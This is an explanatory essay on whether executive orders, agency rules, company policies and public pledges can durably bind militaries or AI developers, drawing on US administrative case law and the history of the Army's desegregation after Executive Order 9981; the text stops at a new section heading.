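# Can non-statutory rule changes durably bind militaries or AI developers?

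## What non-statutory rules are and what it means for them to bind

A non-statutory rule is one that an organisation, or the person at its head, adopts without a statute (a law passed by a legislature) fixing its content. Armies, government departments and companies run largely on such rules. US presidents issue them as executive orders, defence secretaries as department directives, and companies as internal policies or public promises. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have put many of their safety commitments in this form. Whoever makes a non-statutory rule can normally revoke it, and so can the next holder of the office.

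Even within one organisation, some of these rules last for generations and others for a few years. In 1948 President Harry Truman ordered equal treatment and opportunity in the US armed services regardless of race, colour, religion or national origin, and his order still stands. The rules on whether transgender people may serve have changed four times since 2016. Legal form does not explain the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, Truman's order drew on the president's authority as commander in chief, and presidents are generally free to repeal their predecessors' orders. Any of Truman's successors could therefore have withdrawn his order by signing a new one.

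### The instruments

The main instruments differ in who can change them, how, and who can make anyone obey them in the meantime.

| Instrument | Who can change it | By what steps | Who can enforce it while it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress; a court can strike it down | Both houses pass a new statute and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto | Courts, when the government or an affected person sues |
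| Regulation made by notice and comment | The agency that issued it; Congress, by statute | The agency publishes a proposal, considers public responses and gives reasons that can survive a lawsuit | Courts, against the public and usually against the agency too |
| Executive order | Any sitting president; Congress, unless the order rests on powers that belong to the president alone | The president signs a new order, with no waiting period | The president, over officials; courts generally do not |
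| Presidential memorandum | As for an executive order | The president signs a new document, often with no duty to publish it | As for an executive order |
| Department directive | The head of the department, or the president by instructing that person | Staff redraft it and the head or a deputy signs | Superiors, through orders and discipline; courts seldom |
| Agency guidance | The agency that issued it | Officials issue a replacement, usually without public comment | Superiors; courts, unpredictably |
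| Contract | Both parties together | They sign an amendment; a party that simply walks away may owe damages | Either party, in court |
| Company policy | The company's managers or board | They decide internally and may or may not publish the change | Managers and board; outsiders only where a contract or law gives them a hold |
| Public pledge | Whoever made it | The maker announces a change, or quietly stops keeping the promise | Customers, staff and the press, through reputation; courts only where some law attaches to the promise |

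Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, found no clear difference between executive orders and presidential proclamations other than their titles, and no general legal requirement that a president use a particular form of directive for a given task. An executive order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962 sets the procedure for issuing executive orders. A draft goes to the White House budget office, then to the Attorney General, then to the office that publishes the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. A president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence, and presidents have issued significant orders without them.

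Executive orders stay in force after the president who issued them leaves office, but a later president can easily revoke them. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009, each within a month of taking office.

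A regulation is harder to undo. *Agency Self-Regulation* (Magill, 2009), a study of why US agencies voluntarily limit their own freedom, distinguishes two burdens. The agency must spend staff time and money writing the new rule, and it must then persuade a court that it had good reasons for departing from the old one, using reasons it recorded at the time rather than ones its lawyers came up with later. Much military policy is not subject to these burdens, because the statute that requires notice and comment exempts military functions.

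### Three senses of "bind"

A rule may bind the issuer's subordinates now, the issuer until the issuer changes it, or the issuer's successors. People who argue about whether a rule is "binding" are often using the word in different senses.

Almost every rule in the table binds subordinates. The head of a large agency cannot take the thousands of decisions that frontline officials take each month, and those officials have their own incentives and know more about each case. The head therefore controls them through written rules. The sanction for breaking a rule may be wholly internal. An official who ignores the rule risks a reprimand or dismissal, while a member of the public harmed by the breach may have no remedy.

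Binding the issuer is harder, because someone else has to enforce the rule. US courts will, under certain conditions, hold an agency to its own rule for as long as the rule stands. Magill points out that the law could instead have let each new administration start free of its predecessor's self-imposed limits. That would make government more responsive to elections but less stable. The constraint can also be useful to agencies. When a president or a powerful member of Congress presses an official for a favour, the official can refuse by citing the rule, and the politician then has to get the rule changed. Courts generally do not enforce executive orders, however.

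No rule in the table, not even a statute, binds successors in the strict sense of putting a policy beyond their reach. The US Supreme Court held in 1853 that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of the powers that the people have given it (quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)*, 2013). *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) uses a ban on bicycles in a park to show that the obstacle is legal rather than logical. Suppose the ban comes with a clause that only a two-thirds majority may repeal it. A later legislature can repeal the clause by a simple majority and then repeal the ban the same way. But if the clause also requires a two-thirds majority for its own repeal, a simple majority can no longer repeal either one. A legislature could write such a law, but American courts have refused to give effect to attempts of this kind.

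An agency is even less able to bind its successors. It cannot decree that only Congress may change its policy, because it has no authority over Congress or the president. It can make change harder, for instance by requiring both its chief lawyer and the head of the relevant programme to agree before any policy changes, but a later agency head can repeal that requirement too.

### Three tests of durability, and the cost of reversal

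"Lasting", like "binding", needs careful definition. A rule has *formal survival* if nobody has revoked it. It has *survival of content* if it still requires what it required at the start, after any amendments and new definitions. *Compliance* is whether the organisation does what the rule requires.

The park example shows that a rule can survive formally while losing its content or people's compliance. Suppose the two-thirds clause holds, and a hostile majority leaves the ban alone but defines "bicycle" as a two-wheeled vehicle built before 1900. The ban survives formally but loses its content. Suppose instead that the majority orders the park police to concentrate on litter and ignore cyclists. The ban then keeps its content, but people stop complying with it. Posner and Vermeule, who devised both examples, are not much troubled by them because courts routinely expose evasion in tax and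 constitutional cases. That reply assumes that a court or some other outsider can expose the evasion. With an internal directive or a company policy, the people who write the new definition often also judge whether it is faithful to the old one.

An order can also stand without achieving its purpose. In his first week in office in 2009, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it in July 2024.

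If any successor may revoke a rule, how long the rule lasts depends on how hard it is to undo, whether in time, money, lawsuits, votes or reputation. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through legal barriers to change, from functional entrenchment, which achieves the same result politically. Its best example is Social Security, the US public pension scheme. No special legal barrier protects the programme from repeal, but it created a large group of people with a reason to defend it, and Franklin Roosevelt designed it with that in mind.

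Suppose the head of a coastguard orders every patrol boat to carry a paramedic. Her successor would rather spend the £3 million a year on radar, and he can cancel the order with one e-mail. If he takes over a month after she signed it, he cancels it and hardly anyone notices. If he takes over eight years later, the service has rebuilt its boats' cabins around treatment bays, it employs 200 paramedics on contracts with years to run, and its younger captains have never sailed without a paramedic. Fishing towns count on the service and would complain loudly to their members of parliament if he cancelled it. He has the same legal power to cancel the order as he would have had after a month, but using it would now cost £20 million and take up most of his first year in the job, so he leaves the order alone.

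Non-statutory rules are hard to reverse partly because of inertia, since they stay in force unless a successor acts to repeal them. Ed Gillespie, a counsellor to George W. Bush, remarked in 2008 that a new order on budget earmarks was one that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with". Contracts are harder still to reverse because a government that wants to leave one must pay damages, so one administration can make it expensive for the next to change policy.

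Long survival, though, is weaker evidence that a rule binds than it may seem. Successors may keep a rule because undoing it would cause them too much trouble, because they like it, or because they have never thought about it. Whether the trouble is enough to deter them is tested only when a leader wants the rule gone and has the power to remove it.

### Who makes rules for the US military

The US Constitution divides authority over the armed forces. Article I, section 8 gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy, and to "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land ...". *Military Regulations*, an essay on that last clause, traces nearly all of Title 10 of the US Code, the statutes that organise the Defense Department and the services, to it. Army appropriations may not last longer than two years, so every Congress must vote on the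 money again and can attach conditions when it does.

Article II makes the president commander in chief. Chief Justice Salmon Chase gave a classic statement of where Congress's power stops and the president's begins in his separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), which the Congressional Research Service (2021) quotes. He wrote that Congress may pass all legislation essential to fighting a war with vigour, except "such as interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

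Rules about who may enlist, and on what terms, seem to regulate the forces, so Congress can legislate on them. Where Congress has not legislated, the president and the defence secretary set their own rules, and much personnel policy has been made this way. How a commander uses a weapon in a campaign falls closer to the president's side of Chase's line.

The division also affects who can undo a president's order. Congress can override an order that uses power it delegated to the president, but, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* explains, it cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers belonging exclusively to the president. Congress could probably have overridden Truman's order, even though it drew on the commander-in-chief power. Congress has express power over the terms of military service, and under the analysis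 that courts take from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the *Youngstown* steel-seizure case of 1952, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

### Whether anyone should be able to bind successors

At the American founding, Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation could not bind another and that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", as *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* recounts. James Madison answered that if laws were "too mutable", they would invite disorder and violence.

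Jefferson's side of the argument now rests mostly on elections. People vote to change policy, and the vote achieves little if the last government's choices cannot be changed. One version treats legislators as the voters' agents, whose authority ends with their term. Another holds that every legislature has equal authority, so none may bind the next. Posner and Vermeule reject this position, which they describe as a universal assumption among scholars. They argue that a rule letting every legislature bind its successors would also treat legislatures equally. Earlier legislatures already have more influence, because fewer laws exist when they act. And nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date and so force later legislatures to act if they want to keep it.

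The case for binding is that it lets others rely on a promise. A lender will charge a government less interest if a future government cannot easily repudiate the debt. Investors stay away from a state that may seize their property when it runs short of cash, whatever it promises today. An AI developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model may hope that rivals and governments will act on the promise, but they have reason to do so only to the extent that they expect the developer to keep it.

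American law already protects reliance to a considerable extent. In *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, Serkin observes that local governments may not pass unrepealable laws but have become adept at binding their successors through contracts and property transfers. He worries that this takes power from later voters. Levinson and Sachs find the same inconsistency more broadly, with courts and scholars condemning formal entrenchment but mostly ignoring functional entrenchment, though the two can have identical effects.

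The democratic objection seems strongest against rules that one person makes alone. A president who could bind successors by executive order would have, without any legislative vote, a power over future presidents that Congress lacks over future Congresses. The objection is much weaker against companies, which have no electorate, but their managers might lock in a rule they wrote when they knew less about the technology. That is a good reason to let a company amend its promises, but it does not justify amending them without notice or explanation once others have relied on them.

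## When courts make an agency follow its own rules

A US agency can usually repeal its own rules, but until it does, a court may hold the agency to them. Lawyers call this the Accardi principle, after the US Supreme Court's *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), which concerned a benefit the government had no duty to grant.

Joseph Accardi, who was born in Italy, entered the US from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He accepted that the government could deport him but asked it not to, under a statute that let the Attorney General suspend the deportation of certain people of good character. The Attorney General had delegated that discretion by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could dismiss at will. In October 1952, the Attorney General announced a plan to deport "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that his name was on a confidential list of a hundred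 such people, and that the list had circulated among the board's members before they rejected his application.

The justices ruled five to four that Accardi should have a chance to prove this and, if he succeeded, get a new hearing. While the regulation stood, the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision. He could lawfully have reached the same result by calling in the case and reviewing it himself, as the regulation allowed, or by rewriting the regulation. Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that the board was simply the Attorney General's staff, so its decisions were legally his own, whoever had influenced them. He compared suspending a deportation to granting a pardon, which no court supervises.

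Accardi got his chance to prove his claim but lost in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), where the US Supreme Court's majority accepted a trial judge's finding that the board members had made up their own minds. The evidence showed no list as such, though one member had known before the decision that the deportation programme covered Accardi, and another thought he might have known. Justice Hugo Black objected that the finding rested almost entirely on the word of the board members, whom the Attorney General could dismiss at will. So a person can use the principle to win a fair procedure and still get the same result, and much of the evidence of a breach may come from people who work for the rule-maker.

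### The dismissal of John Service

*Service v. Dulles* (1957) set the principle against a much stronger power. John Service was an American diplomat who had served for ten years in China. In 1945 he gave copies of some of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a magazine. The government arrested him under the Espionage Act, a grand jury refused to indict him, and loyalty investigations followed him for the next six years. The State Department's regulations of 1949 laid down how such a case should go:

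1. The department gave the employee written charges.
2. If the employee asked for a hearing, the department's Loyalty Security Board held one and reported its findings.
3. The Deputy Under Secretary reviewed them. He could send the case back to the board, clear the employee, which ended the matter, or decide against the employee, who could then appeal to the Secretary of State.
4. If the Secretary rejected the appeal in a loyalty case, the employee could go to the Loyalty Review Board, a separate body within the Civil Service Commission.
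5. If the Loyalty Review Board sided with the employee, the Secretary could still dismiss him under the McCarran Rider.

The McCarran Rider, a clause that Congress attached each year to the department's funding, let the Secretary dismiss any employee "in his absolute discretion", without a hearing. The regulations allowed him to use that power only at the last step of the dismissal process.

The department's board cleared Service in October 1950 and again in July 1951, and the Deputy Under Secretary approved both decisions. Under the 1949 regulations, those approvals closed the case. The Loyalty Review Board took it up anyway, held its own hearing, and on 13 December 1951 told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that it had a reasonable doubt about Service's loyalty. Acheson dismissed Service the same day, and later said in an affidavit that he had not read the testimony or made any independent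 judgement on the record.

The department had revised its 1949 regulations in May and September 1951, and the two sides disagreed about which version governed. The US Supreme Court found that the dismissal broke both. Under the 1949 version, Acheson had no power to dismiss Service once his deputy had cleared him. The 1951 version required a decision "after consideration of the complete file", and Acheson's affidavit proved that he had not considered it. The government argued that Congress had meant the Secretary to have full discretion, so he could not limit it himself. The justices answered that the department had told Congress in 1950 that it was limiting its use of the rider, and Congress had kept passing the rider unchanged.

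Acheson could have avoided this defeat. Nothing had required the department to limit his discretion, and the regulations bound him only "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged". He could have deleted the provision that made his deputy's clearance final and then used the rider. He would not have needed to invite public comment, because the rule-making statute exempts personnel matters. Under the 1951 version, he could have read the file and reached his own conclusion.

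Changing the rules would probably have done Acheson some political harm. In September 1950 President Truman had written to ask him to give staff procedural protection when he used the rider, and the department had assured senators that it would not persecute loyal employees on flimsy evidence. Acheson would have had to go back on those assurances publicly to dismiss a man his own department had repeatedly cleared.

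In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the US Supreme Court held an agency to its own rules even though the employee had no job protection. William Vitarelli worked for the Interior Department as an education specialist in Palau, a group of Pacific islands that the US then administered. The Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed him without giving a reason, but cited national security, so the department's order on handling security cases applied. The department broke that order in three ways. Officials questioned Vitarelli about people and organisations that the written charges did not mention. They let the hearing stray into his voting record and his views on race, and asked one witness whether he was a religious man. They also used information from a named informant without calling that person for cross-examination. All nine justices agreed that the dismissal was void because the department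 had not followed its own procedures.

The justices split five to four over a new dismissal notice that the department had issued in 1956, during the lawsuit. The notice was backdated to 1954 and gave no reasons. Frankfurter and three colleagues thought it had lawfully dismissed Vitarelli from 1956 onwards. The majority saw it as an attempt to end the lawsuit, and ordered the department to reinstate him. They added that the Secretary remained free to dismiss him lawfully afterwards; he could have done so immediately.

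Courts enforce some internal rules less strictly. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Supreme Court let an agency relax a procedural rule meant to help the agency do its work rather than to protect the people who came before it. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Court let prosecutors use recordings of a taxpayer's conversations with tax investigators, who had made them without the approval their manual required. Neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval, and the taxpayer had not relied on the manual. The justices also feared that agencies would write fewer protective rules if every breach could make a prosecution fail.

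### Why agencies limit themselves

That fear makes sense only if agencies have their own reasons for writing such rules. Magill calls it self-regulation when an agency limits its own discretion without a statute, court order or presidential command requiring it to. Suppose a statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices and an agency enforces it. The agency could bring one case at a time and let companies work out from the results what it objects to. Or it could announce in advance which practices it considers deceptive, promise a hearing to every company it accuses, or require several of its offices to sign off before it acts.

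An agency may bind itself to its own rules to keep junior staff in line, but also to persuade outsiders to rely on its word. The Accardi principle helps with the second aim, because a company has more reason to plan around an agency's promise if a court will enforce it. An agency may also hope to protect a policy from the White House or the next administration, or to get its staff to supply enough of what it needs, such as information and a good reputation.

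Agencies in similar positions differ in whether they publish guidelines for their own decisions. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department publish guidelines on how they judge mergers, and have revised them as antitrust policy has changed. The Federal Communications Commission, which also reviews mergers involving broadcast licences, had published nothing comparable when Magill wrote in 2009. If the choice depends on what an agency's leaders want, a new head may consider a rule a nuisance even though a predecessor adopted it to win trust.

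### What a court asks when an agency changes course

A new agency head can repeal a rule, but a court may then examine the reasons. The modern standard comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under President Carter, the Transportation Department had required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. Under President Reagan, it dropped the requirement because manufacturers were choosing automatic belts for nearly all their cars and drivers could detach them. The Supreme Court threw out the repeal because the department, having objected to detachable belts, had not even considered requiring airbags instead. The court left the choice of policy to the department, which had to start again. In 1984 it issued a different rule, which would phase in automatic protection unless enough states made seat belts compulsory.

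The Supreme Court kept the burden modest in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had for years tolerated an isolated swear word on air, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position and must have good reasons for the new policy. It owes a fuller explanation if its new findings contradict its old ones, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

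In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a policy survived a president's attempt to end it, largely because so many people had come to depend on it. In 2012 the department had announced, in a memorandum signed by one official, that it would not deport certain people who had come to the US as children. About 700,000 of them received this protection, and with it permission to work. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2017 on the ground that it was illegal. Everyone involved in the case agreed that the department could end the programme, but the Supreme Court set the decision aside by five votes to four. It ruled that the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits, or what would happen to people who had built their lives around the programme. The administration was still trying to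 end the programme when it left office seven months after the ruling.

Guidance is normally easier to drop. Agencies use it to tell the public how they read a law or plan to use their powers. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, lets them issue it without notice and comment. In 2006 the Labor Department advised that mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay, and in 2010 it said they did. Lenders argued that such a sharp reversal required public comment. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that an agency can replace an interpretation without public comment because it didn't need comment to issue one. The agency must still be able to defend its reasons in court, so guidance has some protection, but opponents of a change get no advance warning and no months of delay.

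People who challenge a reversal must also show that the agency had previously taken a definite position. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained to the US Supreme Court that the Food and Drug Administration had told them what evidence to submit, then rejected their applications for lacking something else. A lower court had called this a "surprise switcheroo". The justices unanimously disagreed, finding the agency's decisions consistent enough with its earlier statements. According to an account in the National Law Review, the lower court had mistaken ambiguous guidance, full of caveats, for a firm position.

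The agency did go back on its word on one point. It had told companies that their marketing plans would be "critical", then left the plans unread "for the sake of efficiency". Even so, instead of ruling for the companies, the justices sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether the mistake had made any difference, since the agency said it had turned down other applicants with much the same plans.

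The opinion also narrows what counts as reliance. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note, *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025), a belief about how an agency will use its discretion to enforce the law does not count. The immigrants in the 2020 case seem to have had a stronger claim because the department had approved each of them individually and given them work permits. An agency that wants to stay free to change its policy can therefore write vaguely and avoid granting anything specific to anyone.

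### Why the armed forces have more freedom

Military rules have less of this protection. Because 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1) exempts military functions from notice and comment, a defence secretary can sign a new enlistment policy and put it into effect the same day. The exemption covers only rule-making procedure, so the Accardi principle and the duty to have reasons still apply to the Defense Department. But another part of the Act fully excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from this kind of review.

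In practice, the department has much of its freedom because judges are reluctant to intervene. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), a psychiatrist whom the army had drafted for his medical training asked the courts to release him. The army had refused to make him an officer after he declined to say whether he had been a Communist. Jackson, who dissented in Accardi a year later, rejected his claim in the majority opinion. "Judges are not given the task of running the Army," he wrote, and courts should be as careful not to interfere in legitimate army matters as the army should be not to interfere in theirs.

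Taken literally, that would leave soldiers with no way to enforce the rules that protect them. A federal appeals court looked for a middle course in *Mindes v. Seaman* (1971), the case of an air force captain who blamed an inaccurate performance report for the loss of his post. Under its test, a service member must claim a breach of the Constitution, a statute or the service's own regulations, and must first use whatever remedies the service provides. The judge then weighs how strong the claim is, how badly the person will suffer if the court stays out, how far a ruling would interfere with military work, and how much the decision depended on military expertise. Several appeals courts adopted the test, but others rejected it, partly because it lets a judge turn away a good legal claim for reasons of convenience.

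This weighing makes courts more likely to enforce some military rules than others. A sergeant whose commander discharged her without the hearing that army regulations require has a good chance of winning, because a judge can check whether the hearing took place without second-guessing any military judgement. Someone who challenges a change in who may enlist has a weaker chance, because the judge would have to overrule the defence secretary on what makes an effective force. The main challenges to the bans on transgender service have therefore relied on the Constitution.

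Presidential orders are even harder for outsiders to enforce. Most modern executive orders are written as instructions to officials and end by denying that they create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity". A president can also revoke an order without giving reasons, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. A president who has merely lost interest in an order is unlikely to punish officials who ignore it.

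### Working out who can enforce a rule

A reader who wants to know whether anyone can enforce a particular rule can work through these questions in order.

1. Did a government body make it? The Accardi principle does not apply to private companies, so an outsider needs a contract with the company or a law that attaches to its promises.
2. Is the rule still in force? If the agency has repealed it, the only thing left to challenge is the repeal. For a regulation, that means asking whether the agency followed notice and comment, unless an exemption applied, and whether it gave good reasons. For guidance it usually means the reasons alone.
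3. Is it a presidential order? Then the president enforces it, and outsiders generally cannot. If an agency has written the order's contents into a regulation, people can sue over the regulation.
4. Does it require anything definite? The State Department's 1949 regulations promised staff protection under the McCarran Rider only "so far as possible". The department deleted those words in 1951. Had they stayed, and had officials not already been handling Service's case under the regulations, the government would have had a better argument.
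5. Does it protect someone who can sue? A court needs a claimant who has suffered a concrete injury. An employee who has lost a job qualifies. A rule that commanders must test a weapon before using it mainly protects people in distant war zones, who have little prospect of a hearing in an American court, and its enforcement falls to superior officers, inspectors and Congress.
6. Is the rule military? The claimant will normally have to try the service's own complaint procedures first, and may still find that a judge declines to hear the case.
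7. Can the rule-maker change the rule before the court gives judgment, or soon after? If a signature is enough, a claimant may win a hearing, back pay or some time, but the rule itself will last only as long as its maker wants to keep it.

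## Racial desegregation of the US military: how an executive order became hard to reverse

When Harry Truman issued Executive Order 9981 in July 1948, the Army kept nearly all its Black soldiers in separate units and limited them to about a tenth of its troops. By November 1954 it had broken up the last of those units, and resegregating would have meant reorganising the whole Army a second time. The order started the change, but new personnel rules and the Korean War did more to make it hard to reverse.

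### An order that did not mention segregation

The order, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Executive Order 9981*, promises "equality of treatment and opportunity" in the armed services regardless of race. The services were to carry this out "as rapidly as possible", allowing for the time they needed to do so without "impairing efficiency or morale". The order sets no deadline and does not use the words "segregation" or "integration".

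The Army could therefore claim it already complied. Kenneth Royall, the Army secretary, believed that separate units gave Black soldiers equal treatment. General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, told instructors at Fort Knox that the Army would have to keep segregation as long as the country did. Bradley did not know about the order when he spoke, and later apologised to Truman for the confusion. Truman told reporters he meant the order to integrate the forces.

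Truman had deliberately kept the subject away from Congress because he did not want to risk a new draft law in a fight over race. Morris MacGregor describes the politics in *The President Intervenes*, a chapter of his official Army history, which is the fullest account of these years. In October 1947 a presidential committee on civil rights recommended a law against segregation in the forces, but Truman left that proposal out when he sent the committee's programme to Congress in February 1948. Then A. Philip Randolph, leader of the railway sleeping-car porters' union, told a Senate committee that he would urge young men to refuse to register for a segregated draft. The NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation, polled young educated Black people and found that 71 per cent of those of draft age would support Randolph.

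Congress passed the draft law on 19 June after rejecting both an amendment to guarantee segregated units to draftees who wanted them and one to ban segregation altogether. Truman, who needed the urban Black vote in that year's election, signed his order five weeks later, and Randolph called off the boycott. The timing also protected the order because, as MacGregor points out in *Service Interests Versus Presidential Intent*, Congress had already passed the draft and defence spending acts, the two bills that opponents could most easily have amended to weaken it.

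### What the Fahy Committee could do

The order created a seven-member committee, and Truman appointed Charles Fahy, a lawyer, to chair it. The committee could examine the services' rules and practices, call for documents and testimony, and make recommendations to the president and the service secretaries, but it could not give orders.

Fahy did not want to issue demands. The generals had just won a world war, and he expected the public to side with them in any open quarrel. He also thought the services could later disregard a bare directive by citing national security. According to MacGregor's chapter on the negotiations, *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*, Fahy wanted a "program in being" before the committee disbanded.

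The Navy and the Air Force gave him little trouble. The Navy had announced a policy of integration in 1946, but many of its Black sailors still worked as stewards, and few Black recruits wanted to join them. The committee persuaded the Navy to recruit harder among Black high-school students and to give chief stewards the rank of chief petty officer. The Air Force already planned to integrate a large part of its Black personnel, and it soon went further by breaking up all its Black units.

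The Army argued that mixed units would fight badly because white soldiers would resent them. Edwin Kenworthy, the committee's executive secretary, thought moral appeals would fail and proposed to argue that segregation was inefficient. Roy Davenport, a Black civil servant who worked on the Army's manpower, supplied the evidence. The Army sorted its jobs into 490 specialties and published a monthly list of vacancies. It had no places for Black soldiers in 198 of the specialties, although it was short of men in many of them. Only 21 of its 106 advanced school courses admitted Black soldiers, so the Army was leaving jobs empty while refusing to train men whose test scores qualified them.

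Davenport also taught Fahy to read the Army's offers closely. In the spring of 1949 the Army sent the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, a statement of its racial policy that Fahy was inclined to accept. Davenport told Fahy it was worthless because its language was vague enough for personnel officers to continue their existing practice. Johnson rejected that statement and the next one. But on 30 September Johnson approved a third plan without consulting the committee. It opened every specialty to qualified men but kept the limit on Black enlistment and did not generally let Black specialists fill vacancies in white units.

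Truman publicly called the plan a progress report and said the work was unfinished. Some commanders interpreted their new instructions broadly and began to put Black specialists in white units. On 27 October the Army staff sent a second message forbidding this without orders from Washington. Kenworthy routinely left his Pentagon office and desk unlocked because he knew Black staff worked in the message centres. A few days later he found a copy of the message in his drawer and took it to a friend at the *Washington Post*. Gordon Gray, who had succeeded Royall as Army secretary, learned of the message from the newspapers and cancelled it.

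After that, the committee had the stronger position. It was willing to publicise its disagreements with the Army, which the White House badly wanted to avoid. Truman's staff told the Army that any new policy needed White House approval, which would depend on the committee's view. On 16 January 1950, the Army issued a regulation to assign skilled Black soldiers to any unit "without regard to race or color".

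The enlistment quota remained. Because it was full, no Black student who finished high school in June 1949 could join the Army, whatever his marks. The Army feared a large influx of Black recruits if it lifted the limit. Gray agreed to drop the quota on condition that he could bring back racial controls if the numbers became "disproportionate", and Truman accepted. The order opening recruitment went out on 27 March 1950 without a public announcement.

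Some committee members doubted that the Army would keep its word and wanted a permanent body to check. A White House adviser talked them out of putting this in their final report. *Freedom to Serve*, the report that Granger, Palmer and colleagues signed in May 1950, instead predicted equality "within the reasonably near future". Truman relieved the committee of its duties on 6 July and left his order in force. By then the Army had listed openings for Black soldiers in seven specialties beyond the first forty, and had disbanded the two-man office that monitored the policy. Kenworthy concluded that the Army meant to do as little as possible.

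### Korea makes separate units unworkable

The Korean War had begun eleven days before Truman's letter to Fahy. The Army doubled in size in five months, and without the quota it could no longer control how many of its new soldiers were Black. The Black share of first-time recruits rose from 8.2 per cent in March 1950 to 25.2 per cent in August. The Army sent these men to Black units until some were 60 per cent over their authorised strength. Meanwhile, white units in Korea were losing men faster than white replacements arrived.

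Commanders began to fill the gaps with whoever was available. In August 1950 the 9th Infantry Regiment put two Black officers and 89 Black enlisted men into its two white battalions. By May 1951 about 61 per cent of the infantry companies in the Eighth Army, the main American force in Korea, were at least partly mixed. Training camps at home could not predict whether the next draftees would be mostly white or mostly Black, so a camp that kept separate units might have one set of instructors idle and another overworked. All nine training divisions had integrated by March 1951. Even so, *The Army Integrates*, MacGregor's chapter on the war years, reports that 98 per cent of the Army's Black soldiers were still serving in segregated units in April 1951, almost three years after the order.

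On 14 May General Matthew Ridgway, the commander in the Far East, asked for permission to end segregation throughout his command. Washington agreed on 1 July and announced the decision on 26 July, the order's third anniversary.

In March 1951 the Army also asked the Operations Research Office, a Johns Hopkins University office under contract to the Army, to study how best to use Black soldiers. The study, code-named Project Clear, drew on existing records and a battlefield survey by social scientists. It found that large Black units were on average less reliable than large white ones, while small Black units varied widely. Individual Black soldiers in mixed units performed about as well as white soldiers. Integration raised Black morale without lowering white morale, and white soldiers usually came to view it more favourably after experiencing it. White officers in charge of Black units tended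 to blame their difficulties on race, whereas officers of mixed units described theirs as ordinary military problems.

These comparisons were of existing wartime units, which segregation had made different in more than race. In the 24th Infantry, the only all-Black regiment in Korea, 62 per cent of the men had scored in the two lowest bands of the Army's aptitude test, compared with 41 and 46 per cent in the same division's white regiments. The regiment's poor record is therefore weak evidence of how its men would have fought in other units. The finding about individuals in mixed units is more relevant to the decision the Army faced.

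Project Clear came too late to cause the decision on Korea, because Washington had approved Ridgway's plan three weeks before the Army's chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, heard the study's conclusions. Its final report recommended integration worldwide and helped persuade officers who distrusted the Korean example. In December 1951 Collins told every major command to prepare a plan for integration. Most commanders in Europe said that integration could not work there and that the Army would have to abandon it halfway. They began integrating in April 1952, and some later listed it among their main achievements. By October 1953, 95 per cent of the Army's Black soldiers were in mixed units. The last sizeable all-Black unit, the 94th Engineer Battalion in Europe, closed in November 1954.

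### The National Guard and the towns around the bases

Change came more slowly where the department shared authority with others. In peacetime the states run the National Guard, a part-time reserve, while the Army pays for and recognises its units. New Jersey's 1947 constitution banned segregation in its militia, and Royall exempted the state from the Army's rule against mixed companies. The governors of Connecticut and Minnesota wanted the same exemption. Royall would defer to a state's constitution or legislature but not to a governor acting alone, because the next governor could quickly reverse the decision and throw the Guard into confusion. When the regular Army planned its integration in 1951 and 1952, its personnel staff wanted to leave out Guard units under state control, and the Guard's position was still in dispute in the early 1960s.

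Off base, Black soldiers met segregated housing, schools, restaurants and cinemas, but most officers thought the military should not interfere in civilian life. In 1962 President Kennedy, with the support of his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, appointed a committee under the lawyer Gerhard Gesell, which documented how this segregation damaged morale. McNamara's directive of July 1963 extended the policy of equal treatment into nearby communities and made local commanders chiefly responsible for carrying it out through persuasion. He did not use his power to put property off limits to service members until 1967, when he applied it to landlords who refused Black tenants. In his closing chapter, *Conclusion*, MacGregor judges that the Civil Rights Act of 1964, passed a year after the directive, did the most to open civilian businesses to Black soldiers. He also thinks the Department of Defense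 neglected discrimination in promotion, assignment and military justice, and that addressing it might have prevented some of the racial conflict of the Vietnam years.

### Why nobody reversed it

The four services gave up segregation at different times, so their histories offer a rough test of what the order itself achieved.

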